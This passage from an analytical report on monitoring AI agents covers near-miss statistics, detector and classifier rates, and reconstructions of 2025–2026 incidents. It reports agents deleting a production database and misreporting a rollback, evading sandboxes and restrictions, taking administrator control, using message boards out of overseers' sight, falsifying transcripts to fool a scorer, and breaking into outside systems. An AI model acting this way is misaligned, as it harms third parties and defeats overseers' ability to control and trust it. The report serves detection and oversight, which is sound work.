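5. Repeat with a booking that really is from that morning, and fail the test if the agent refuses.

Without the fifth step, an agent that refused every cancellation would pass.

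One pass is weak evidence that the revised agent is fixed, because agents vary between attempts. If the old agent made the mistake in 8% of attempts, the revised agent would need 36 attempts without it before luck became an unlikely explanation, since the old agent would have only about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05).

Running the agent many times is slow and costs money, so some tests use stored traces instead. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) presents a system that checks recorded traces whenever developers build a new version of their software. The system checks which tools the agent called and with what arguments, whether identifiers, quotations and numbers in the answer appear in the tool results, and whether the calls came in the right order. In one case, an agent searches a product catalogue and then fetches the right product. The answer is correct, but the rules for that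 task allowed only a direct fetch, so the trace fails. Someone who knows the workflow has to decide whether such an extra search matters.

The system classified all 55 of Gupta's cases correctly, 30 with a fault and 25 without. He wrote the cases himself, gave each faulty one a single fault that one of the three checks should catch, and used no live agent. The result shows that the checks work as designed, but not how they would perform on real traces. They would miss some faults, such as a false statement that contains no identifier, quotation or number.

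Replaying a stored trace tests only the guard, because the agent's actions are already fixed. To find out whether a new model or instruction has brought back an old fault, the team has to run the new version and check the traces it produces. Gupta also advises against automatically replacing the expected behaviour with whatever the latest version does. If an update made the agent skip the booking look-up, automatic replacement would make skipping it the expected behaviour.

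Testing a fix on known failures exaggerates its benefit. The guards added 30 points on eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues had chosen because the target fault was common in them, but only 12.4 points across all 50 airline tasks. A team should therefore set aside some cases that nobody uses while designing the fix. Anthropic did this when Apollo Research retested the strengthened classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never received.

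The weekly sample of 25 unflagged runs is too small to confirm that a fault in 1% of runs has gone. If a program can check the rule, the team can instead run the guard over the trace of every cancellation in the following weeks. Gupta's checks took a few millionths of a second per small trace, so computing time is hardly an obstacle, though a guard that fetches booking records will be slower. Reviewers then need to read only the cancellations that the guard flags, plus a few that it passes.

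## What near-miss counts say about the risk of an incident

An airline that runs a guard over every cancellation gets a count of skipped checks each week. To find out how many wrongful refunds that count implies, it can start from an identity:

incident rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss turns harmful

Rabinovich and colleagues found skipped checks in about 12% of Claude Sonnet 4's airline runs with a state-changing call. If every skipped check concerned a customer's claim and 5% of such claims were false, 0.6% of these runs (0.12 × 0.05) would break the refund rule. In 10,000 of these runs, the airline would pay 60 refunds it didn't owe. Over all runs, the model's near-miss rate was 7%, so on the same assumptions an airline should expect 35 such refunds in 10,000 runs of all kinds.

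A near miss ends well by definition, so the 12% leaves out skipped checks on false claims. Dividing by the share of claims that are true corrects for this (0.12 / 0.95 ≈ 12.6%) and raises the estimated incident rate to 0.63%. The correction is small when false claims are rare, but it would double the estimate if half the claims were false.

The 5% is invented, but an airline can measure the real figure because it has the booking dates. If it checks 100 claims and finds five false, the true share is probably between 2% and 11%. The incident rate would then be between 0.3% and 1.3%.

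If an agent moves a customer to a new flight without looking up its status, the chance of harm depends on the share of flights that are unavailable. Honesty is irrelevant here, as it is for many skipped checks. When a barrier stops an action, the chance of harm depends on how often that barrier fails. A team should therefore multiply the number of near misses by the chance of harm separately for each rule, then add up the results.

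### When dishonest customers look for the gap

The sum also assumes that the agent is as likely to check a false claim as a true one. Dishonest customers can try different wordings until one works, then reuse it and tell others. Rabinovich and colleagues warn that skipped checks may become severely harmful in conversations designed to exploit them. The table gives three invented cases, each with 10,000 runs:

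| | False claims | Checks skipped on true claims | Checks skipped on false claims | Near misses | Wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks for the gap | 5% | 12% | 12% | 1,140 | 60 |
| Dishonest customers find a wording that works | 5% | 12% | 80% | 1,140 | 400 |
| The wording spreads | 20% | 12% | 80% | 960 | 1,600 |

From the first row to the last, near misses fall while wrongful refunds rise from 60 to 1,600. A team that watched only the near misses would conclude that things had improved slightly.

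The 80% figure is plausible. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a simulated customer lied to get a cancellation, and agents without guards went wrong in at least 15 of 16 attempts. Multiplying by the share of false claims measured among the skipped checks, rather than among customers in general, gives the right answer. In the second row, that share is 400 out of 1,540, or 26%.

### Heinrich's triangle

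Safety engineers have long wanted a ready-made figure for the chance that a near miss turns harmful. In the 1930s, Herbert Heinrich, an American pioneer of workplace safety, analysed about 50,000 incidents and proposed a ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries to one major injury. If the ratio held for AI agents, a team with 300 near misses could expect about one serious incident.

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) sets out the case against a fixed ratio. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check his numbers, and his categories were too general for others to repeat his work. A study in healthcare found no fixed ratio, although several studies elsewhere did find a proportional one. The invented airline shows how easily the ratio can change, from 19 near misses per wrongful refund in the first row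 to about three in the second and fewer than one in the third.

Heinrich's followers also argue that minor and severe events share causes, so preventing the minor ones prevents the severe ones too. Yorio and Moore report that some studies found the same causes and others found distinct ones. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) cites Linda Bellamy's analysis of 23,000 serious incidents. She concluded that frequent, less severe events can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. The paper also cites the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which found that injury rates do not effectively predict a plant's risk of catastrophe.

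Bellamy's conclusion seems the most useful for agents. Skipped booking look-ups are a reasonable guide to wrongful refunds, but a poor guide to whether a coding agent will delete a production database. A company that halves its skipped look-ups has no reason to think it has reduced the risk of a deletion, and combining near misses of both kinds into one "near-miss total" hides this difference.

### Whether near misses predict accidents

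Some of the largest studies come from American mines, which must report events such as explosions and roof falls even if nobody gets hurt. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether events in one year predicted a death at the same mine the next year. Each reported event without an injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a fatal event. After they controlled for hours worked and other kinds of incident, the figure fell to 2%.

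Much of the raw relationship therefore came from size, because a big mine has more incidents of every kind. Another of their comparisons shows this more clearly. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries had 17 times the odds of a fatal event in the next year, compared with mines that lost none, but 2.7 times the odds after adjusting for hours worked.

Yorio and Moore found the triangle under some definitions of severity but not others. With the regulator's categories, injuries with no lost working days were a stronger warning than injuries with lost days, the reverse of the order expected in a triangle. When they grouped mines by total days lost, the order was as expected. A team that grades agents' near misses from 0 to 10 could have the same problem if it redefines the grades.

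Yorio, Haas and colleagues repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. After controlling for hours worked, they found 3% higher odds of a fatal event for each near miss in the year before. The two samples overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. Neither model controls for the type of mine, and nearly half of the mines produce sand and gravel, where a roof fall is hardly possible. Some of the remaining effect may reflect the greater danger of working underground.

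They also tested the reverse, whether a fatal event affects near-miss reporting. In the year after a fatal event, a mine's near-miss reports rose by 67%. They think this is because a death makes people more aware of near misses and more willing to report them. A rise in reports can therefore result from greater attention as well as greater danger. They also cite earlier research on commercial aviation, which found that fewer reported incidents were associated with more deaths.

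In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) studied a much milder event, hard braking, on roads in Virginia and California. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, used data from phones connected to cars through Google's Android Auto and divided the number of events by the distance driven. Eighteen times as many stretches of road had hard braking as had a reported crash. One motorway junction near San Francisco, with more than 80 crashes in ten years, had over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for Californian freeways.

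Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, but the relationship was much stronger in Virginia (coefficient 0.23) than in California (0.02). If the model uses natural logarithms, twice the braking rate goes with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. A company that measured the relationship between near misses and incidents for one agent and applied it to another could be wrong by a similar factor.

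The study also compares braking data from September 2025 with crashes from the ten years before, so it is not a forecast. Arora and Li (2026) add in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* that the results identify risky stretches of road but don't support conclusions about drivers independent of location. Near misses by agents may likewise be more useful for identifying dangerous tools and tasks than for ranking models.

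Traffic researchers can also estimate crash risk without waiting for crashes, by measuring how close each near miss came. The usual measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. As *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) explains, researchers fit a curve to the closest calls and extend it to zero seconds, which is a crash. If Z is the largest value of time to collision with its sign reversed, and G is the fitted distribution, the crash risk is:

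R = Pr(Z ≥ 0) = 1 − G(0)

*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes that this extra step estimates how likely a crash is, which counting the near misses below some threshold doesn't do by itself. With agents, there is rarely anything similar to measure. When an agent cancels something without verifying the claim behind it, that claim is either true or false, so no measurement like "two seconds away" shows how close the cancellation came to being wrongful. The number of machines that a blocked command would have reached measures how bad the harm would have been, not how close it came to happening.

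Near-miss counts can also go unused. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. Michigan Public (2025) reports that between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 close-proximity events between commercial planes and helicopters, about one event for every 62 operations. In 85 of these events, or about one for every 11,000 operations, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

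The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had data on these repeated encounters but neither analysed them sufficiently nor acted in time. Gizmodo reports that near-collisions were reviewed case by case. Reviewing each event by itself makes it hard to notice that the same two routes keep producing them. The count of 85 would be more informative next to figures for other airports, though, and a single collision can't establish a ratio of near misses to accidents.

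### How many flags are real

The studies of mines and roads count events that really happened. A classifier's flags are harder to interpret because many are false alarms. Let p be the share of calls that are harmful, f the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate. The share of flags that are real is then:

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

Anthropic measured 0.4% for f and 17% for m in auto mode's classifier. The table extends the earlier one-in-a-thousand example to rarer and more common harmful calls, again out of 100,000:

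| Harmful calls | Harmful calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | All flags | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 408 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 483 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 1,226 | 68% |

Harmful calls are ten times as common in the second row as in the first, but the number of flags is only 18% higher. A few users with unusual but harmless deployment scripts could increase flags by the same amount.

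Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve this. The 0.4% was estimated from about 40 false flags in 10,000 calls, so the true rate could be about 0.29% to 0.54%. In every 100,000 calls, that range is 290 to 540 false flags, which is much wider than the difference between the first two rows. Somebody has to read the flags, or a random sample of them. At a minute each, reading all 408 would take about seven hours and turn up eight real cases, which may be worth it if one of the eight is a mass deletion.

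The chance of at least one false flag, about 10% in a session of 26 calls, is much higher over 200 harmless calls:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

This assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that needs the same odd-looking command six times will probably get the same false flag six times. If false flags always came in groups of four, sessions would still average 0.8 false flags, but only about 18% of sessions would have any. A team should therefore merge repeated flags for the same command before counting, and count flagged sessions separately.

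### What nine misses or no incidents can show

The classifier's 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate between 9% and 30% (Wilson interval). Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Narrowing the range to three percentage points either side would take about 600 cases.

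The width matters when a team uses blocked calls to estimate how many got through. If reviewers confirm that 83 blocks were real, the estimate is:

83 × 0.17 / 0.83 = 17

Across the whole interval, however, it could be from 9 to 35. A small test set also makes it hard to compare versions. If a new classifier missed five of 52 different cases, the range for its miss rate would be about 4% to 21%, which overlaps heavily with the old classifier's range. Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise.

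Many teams will have no known incidents at all. The formula for the review sample also works in reverse. If n runs contain no incidents, the highest rate p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record is:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 runs without a wrongful refund, a rate of up to 0.3% remains plausible. The 0.6% from the start of this section would be hard to defend, because at that rate the chance of seeing no wrongful refunds in 1,000 runs is only about 0.2%. Either customers lie less often than the airline assumed, or wrongful refunds went unnoticed.

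If staff would notice only half of all incidents, the limit doubles to 6/n. The n runs must also come from the same agent under similar conditions, so the count restarts when the model changes. To show that a disaster happens less than once in 100,000 runs, an airline with 10,000 runs a week would need 30 weeks without one, and few companies leave an agent unchanged for that long.

Only runs in which the incident could have happened belong in n. A count of zero can mislead when there are few such runs. Li and colleagues found that roads with no recorded hard braking had slightly higher crash rates than roads with a little, because too few of the cars that supplied data had driven on them. Similarly, if an agent handled three cancellations last month and skipped no checks, three runs are too few to show that it rarely skips them.

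### Why a count goes up

Suppose the airline's dashboard shows 1,440 skipped checks in March and 2,376 in April, an increase of 65%. The agent could still have become more careful:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 40,000 | 48,000 |
| Runs with a state-changing call | 50% | 55% |
| Those runs with a skipped check | 12% | 10% |
| Skipped checks that the detector finds | 60% | 90% |
| Skipped checks counted | 1,440 | 2,376 |

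There were more runs, more of them made a state-changing call, and the detector improved. Dividing by the number of runs with a state-changing call removes the first two effects, but the measured rate still rises from 7.2% to 9.0%. The true rate fell, which a reader can't tell without knowing how much the detector improved.

Changing the detector can easily shift the rate by this much, since the four detectors that Rabinovich and colleagues compared gave rates from 5% to 17% on the same runs. A new agent model may skip more or fewer checks and also write its calls in a form that the detector handles differently.

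Small counts also vary by chance. If events occur independently, a count that averages c usually stays within about 2√c of that average. For an average of 15 severe flags a week, the range is about 7 to 23, so a rise from 15 to 21 could be due to chance alone. For an average of 1,440 a month, the range is only about 5% either way. Counts vary more when flags are not independent, such as when one faulty script triggers a dozen of them.

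### What a target does to the count

A manager who sees these numbers every week may want to set a goal, such as halving near misses by the end of the year. Employees can reach it by preventing near misses or by recording fewer of them. Yorio, Haas and colleagues cite research in construction where efforts to reduce already low injury numbers towards zero were associated with a higher likelihood of deaths. One explanation is that pressure for low numbers encourages people to conceal risks, which then build up.

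RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) describes a similar pattern among construction workers across the United States. States with few reported injuries tended to have more deaths, lower compensation and weaker unions. Safety+Health's *Study finds inverse relationship between injury, fatality rates* gives the researchers' explanation that better compensation gives workers a reason to report injuries. A low injury count was clearly not a sign of safe work, though the states also differ in other ways, including how often inspectors visit.

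Developers who tune an AI agent to lower its near-miss count can end up hiding its mistakes, much as a bonus can lead people to hide theirs. An agent tuned to avoid triggering the detector might learn to look up every booking and then ignore the result, as in the original K7M2QX run. The near-miss count would fall to zero while the airline kept paying wrongful refunds.

People can meet a target for more reports by filing trivial ones. It is safer to set targets for the review itself, such as how soon someone reads each severe flag or what share of deliberately planted faults the reviewers catch. These targets also need care, because a reviewer can meet a deadline by skimming.

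### Making a trend readable

The best denominator is the number of times the rule applied. For the refund rule, that means attempted cancellations, and for the flight-status rule, flight changes and new bookings. Both are more informative than "per 1,000 runs". Severe near misses also need their own line on the chart, because a large change in them can barely move the total. At Reagan National, doubling the 85 closest encounters would have raised the total of 15,214 by about half a percent.

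Three audits that stay the same from month to month help separate the possible causes of a change:

- Fixed test tasks: every new version of the agent attempts the same tasks, and the same old detector scores them. A change in the result comes from the agent.
- Fixed stored traces: every new version of the detector runs over the same labelled traces. A change in the result comes from the detector.
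- A fixed reading routine: people read the weekly review's random sample under the same written instructions each month. This gives a rate that doesn't depend on the detector.

Together with the live rate, the first two point to the likeliest explanation:

| Live near-miss rate | Fixed test tasks | Fixed stored traces | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | no change | the agent skips more checks |
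| up | no change | more flags | the detector has become more sensitive |
| up | no change | no change | customers or their requests have changed |
| no change | up | fewer flags | the agent is worse and the detector is missing it |

The last row is the most dangerous because people are unlikely to investigate a flat line. The third row can also mean that the test tasks no longer resemble what customers ask for.

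When a team replaces its detector, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks. If the new one finds 1.5 times as many skipped checks in the same runs, the team can mark the change on the chart and allow for that factor when comparing the two periods. Running the new detector over old traces is better, if their content still exists.

Fixed tests also become less useful over time. Developers who see the same 50 tasks every month will eventually adjust the agent until it passes them, and some expected answers become wrong when an airline changes its refund rules. A team can hold some tasks back from the developers and introduce new tasks a few months before retiring the old ones, so that it can run both sets on at least one version of the agent.

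## How real agent incidents came to light

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin described the episode in public posts at the time. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but its account could still write to the live database, so nothing stopped the command. The agent then told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but it worked when he tried it.

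The deletion was a clear case of an authorised but wrong action. The instruction and the command were in the same session, and Lemkin noticed quickly because the data was his. He had already complained that the agent was inventing data, so there had been some warning. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones.

AI companies often run thousands of agents internally, with nobody waiting for each result. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident describes an earlier case that also began with valid access. That spring, agents in training shared a login to Artifactory, a store of software packages, so that they could install what they needed. On 12 May, one of them left a file there asking whether any other agent had a document it needed for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. They did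 this with the login OpenAI had given them to install software, without exploiting a security flaw. An internal team noticed some of the activity around 26 May, two weeks after the first note. By then, agents had also exploited a flaw to reach the internet, which they were not authorised to do.

Independent researchers found a similar case. Drawing on their account, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for about two months. The researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. Anyone may edit the wiki, so the agents could make these edits without breaking in, but the edits were plainly unwelcome. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent then posted a workaround for the others.

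### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate, then broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's summary says that they used unauthorised channels and accessed third-party systems, so this incident went far beyond authorisation. Several events in the weeks before it had left records:

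| Date in 2026 | Event | Response at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | agents reach the internet despite restrictions | an internal team observes some of the activity |
| 27 June | a monitoring tool flags scanning inside the research network | on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that stopping the run isn't required |
| 4–5 July | heavy agent traffic makes the package store unavailable | responders find that agents have administrator control, shut the store down and revoke credentials |
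| 7 July | cyber evaluations resume | new restrictions are in place |
| 8 July | agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | none reported |
| 11–13 July | agents break into Hugging Face | none reported |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | a monitoring tool flags unusual account activity | staff investigate and begin shutting the evaluation down |
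| 20 July | credentials in the agents' files match ones Hugging Face has already replaced | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |

On 27 June, the on-call staff knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the store both to communicate and to move through the network. They misjudged how much this mattered. After the outage in July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of agents talking to one another.

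Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which it had caught and contained, five days before OpenAI announced that its models were behind it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI didn't notice until well after the attack had been contained, which fits the dates in OpenAI's report.

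According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing which model had produced them. The address of OpenAI's package store also appeared in the company's investigation, but neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI made the connection until they compared their findings.

### METR's reading of the traces

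Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

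OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample was useful for following the attack but couldn't show how many agents used the board without joining in. OpenAI later added an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by a wider search for agents that had used the board. To estimate what was missing, METR took 100 random messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the board's activity.

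Most transcripts lacked a small part of the run, often because the agent's workspace had reset. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them, and it checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Some transcript entries were false. Agents incorrectly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the task as intended, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. In roughly 90 transcripts, about 7% of the total, at least one tool call appeared to run a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see.

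Neither report resolves this difference. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that nobody altered the stored logs and METR is counting commands that were already misleading when the software stored them. METR also can't rule out later tampering, because agents had gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July and OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July.

People couldn't read all this in six days, so METR delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's code change without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR checked what it could, but expects that other errors remain.

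The two organisations also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they had already found a way to produce the answers and thought they might be disqualified for using it. METR's explanation better fits the messages it describes, although its summaries depend partly on those unreliable readers. The motive affects the remedy, since hiding the answers more securely wouldn't stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

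### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent gained access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the portal initially denied the agent some of the information, and the agent got round the restriction. The request was harmless, but getting round the restriction went beyond the agent's authorisation. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

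Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's inquiry will also examine why government systems failed to detect it. OpenAI found the activity in August (on the 11th, according to TechRadar), by which time the record of the run had existed for nearly eight weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays OpenAI's account, says the company was reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face incident.

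OpenAI notified the government by emailing a public mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the access. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts". Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that staff read the email the next day, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Emails and texts covered later in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also point to delays in Canberra.

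A monitor can check a run for warning signs such as a refusal followed by a workaround. If someone had read this run in June, OpenAI would have known before the Hugging Face breach that its agents could break into outside systems during an ordinary research task.

### Anthropic's search through old runs

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified three incidents by the second. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, and that the earliest dated to April.

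Someone reading runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 of them, or 39%, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic found them quickly because it knew what to look for.

In each case, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left a connection open. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target but reached the systems of real organisations instead. No Anthropic control blocked the connection, so reaching the internet was authorised in the narrow technical sense. But the break-ins went beyond authorisation because the organisations had not given anyone permission to enter their systems.

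The traces showed clear warnings in the models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in all four of its runs but continued. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it wasn't and published the package. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's automatic checks removed it. An internal test model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in.

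The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped. It doesn't say how many other runs reached the internet without harming anyone. That near-miss count would show whether the six harmful runs were most of the problem or a small part of it.

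### AISI's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a measurement made by reading traces. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, with seven models, in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. After an alert on 28 July, it scanned all the transcripts automatically and had experts read them. They found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 runs:

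| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the 8% would be about 4.5% to 14%. They weren't entirely independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later ones used. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so counting runs is better than counting actions. Some prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. These problems make the 8% a poor estimate for ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

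Most of these actions are closer to "authorised but wrong" than the laboratories' breaches were. Agents with permission to use the internet opened accounts, sent messages and proposed code changes, all everyday activities. But they used fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and GitHub confirmed that some of this broke its terms. One agent also used an anonymity network to get round restrictions on GitHub, which went beyond misusing the access AISI had given it.

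AISI's security team noticed that traffic, not anything in the trace. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitor designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The volunteer had meanwhile refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, which makes them useful near misses.

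### How long detection took

The delays below run from the first known wrong action to the first known detection, except where the table gives a later date as well:

| Incident and start | First noticed by | Delay | Earlier warning | What happened to the trace | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database, July 2025 | the user | short, exact time unpublished | complaints about invented data | the user read it promptly | yes, but wrong |
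| Anthropic evaluations, April 2026 | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 12–16 weeks for the earliest | not reported | unread | no, though the connection was open |
| OpenAI message board, 12 May 2026 | an internal team, about 26 May | about 14 days | stray files since 20 April | its significance was missed | yes, but wrong, until agents bypassed restrictions |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, 11 August | 54 days, and 84 until it told the government | a refusal in the same run | unread | no |
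| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July | up to 5 days, and 9 until OpenAI knew | several from May onwards | early signs misjudged, the rest read late | no |
| AISI evaluation, 25 July 2026 | AISI, 28 July | 3 days | not reported | read after a network alert | partly |

Anthropic and OpenAI already had traces of the April and June break-ins but hadn't read them with the right question in mind. In the Hugging Face case, people investigated early signs but underestimated them. METR did find gaps in the records, but missing records weren't the main problem in any of these cases. The alerts that finally started the investigations at OpenAI and AISI came from account activity and network traffic, which the agents' traces don't include. The traces were more useful afterwards, for working out what had happened and how far it had spread.

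OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, including the whole-run monitor for its long-running model. But it had concentrated them on internal coding work and paid less attention to research workloads such as these evaluations.

These delays can't be used to estimate how long a typical incident goes unnoticed, because they exclude incidents that nobody has discovered yet. The discoveries also weren't independent, because the Hugging Face breach prompted the reviews that found both the Medicare access and Anthropic's three incidents. Part of the apparent surge in summer 2026 therefore came from companies looking harder. In American mines, near-miss reports similarly rose in the year after a death.

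### Which warnings people could have recognised

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. That criticism is fair, particularly of the decision on 27 June, but people call an event a "warning sign" once they know what followed. The on-call staff received an alert about scanning during a hacking evaluation, where some scanning is normal. OpenAI doesn't report how many similar alerts led to nothing. Ignoring this one was careless if only two earlier alerts had led to nothing, but looks more understandable if two hundred had.

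On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared system, which was serious regardless of what happened next. They treated it as a security problem, fixed the flaws within a day or so and let the evaluations resume on 7 July. One can criticise that decision even without knowing about Hugging Face, because the fixes did not make the agents any less willing to look for new flaws.

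OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly on the message board and in their reasoning. But the company improved its searches for this behaviour after studying the incident, and it does not report a false-alarm rate. The team had also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

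For that reason, OpenAI's new response rule may matter more than the earlier page. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under this rule, someone on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false for the activity to continue, rather than having to make the case for stopping it.

A company can test how visible a precursor was by giving reviewers the records up to the day of the decision, without the outcome. It should mix these with records of similar alerts from evaluations that ended harmlessly, and ask reviewers which runs they would stop. If they would stop the dangerous run but few of the others, the warning was recognisable. If they would stop nearly everything, the precursor was probably clear only in retrospect.

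This test also requires records of the harmless alerts. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and to investigate the most serious cases, ideally with independent researchers. If the logs also included the alerts that staff dismissed and their reasons at the time, those researchers could judge decisions like the one on 27 June by what people knew when they made them.
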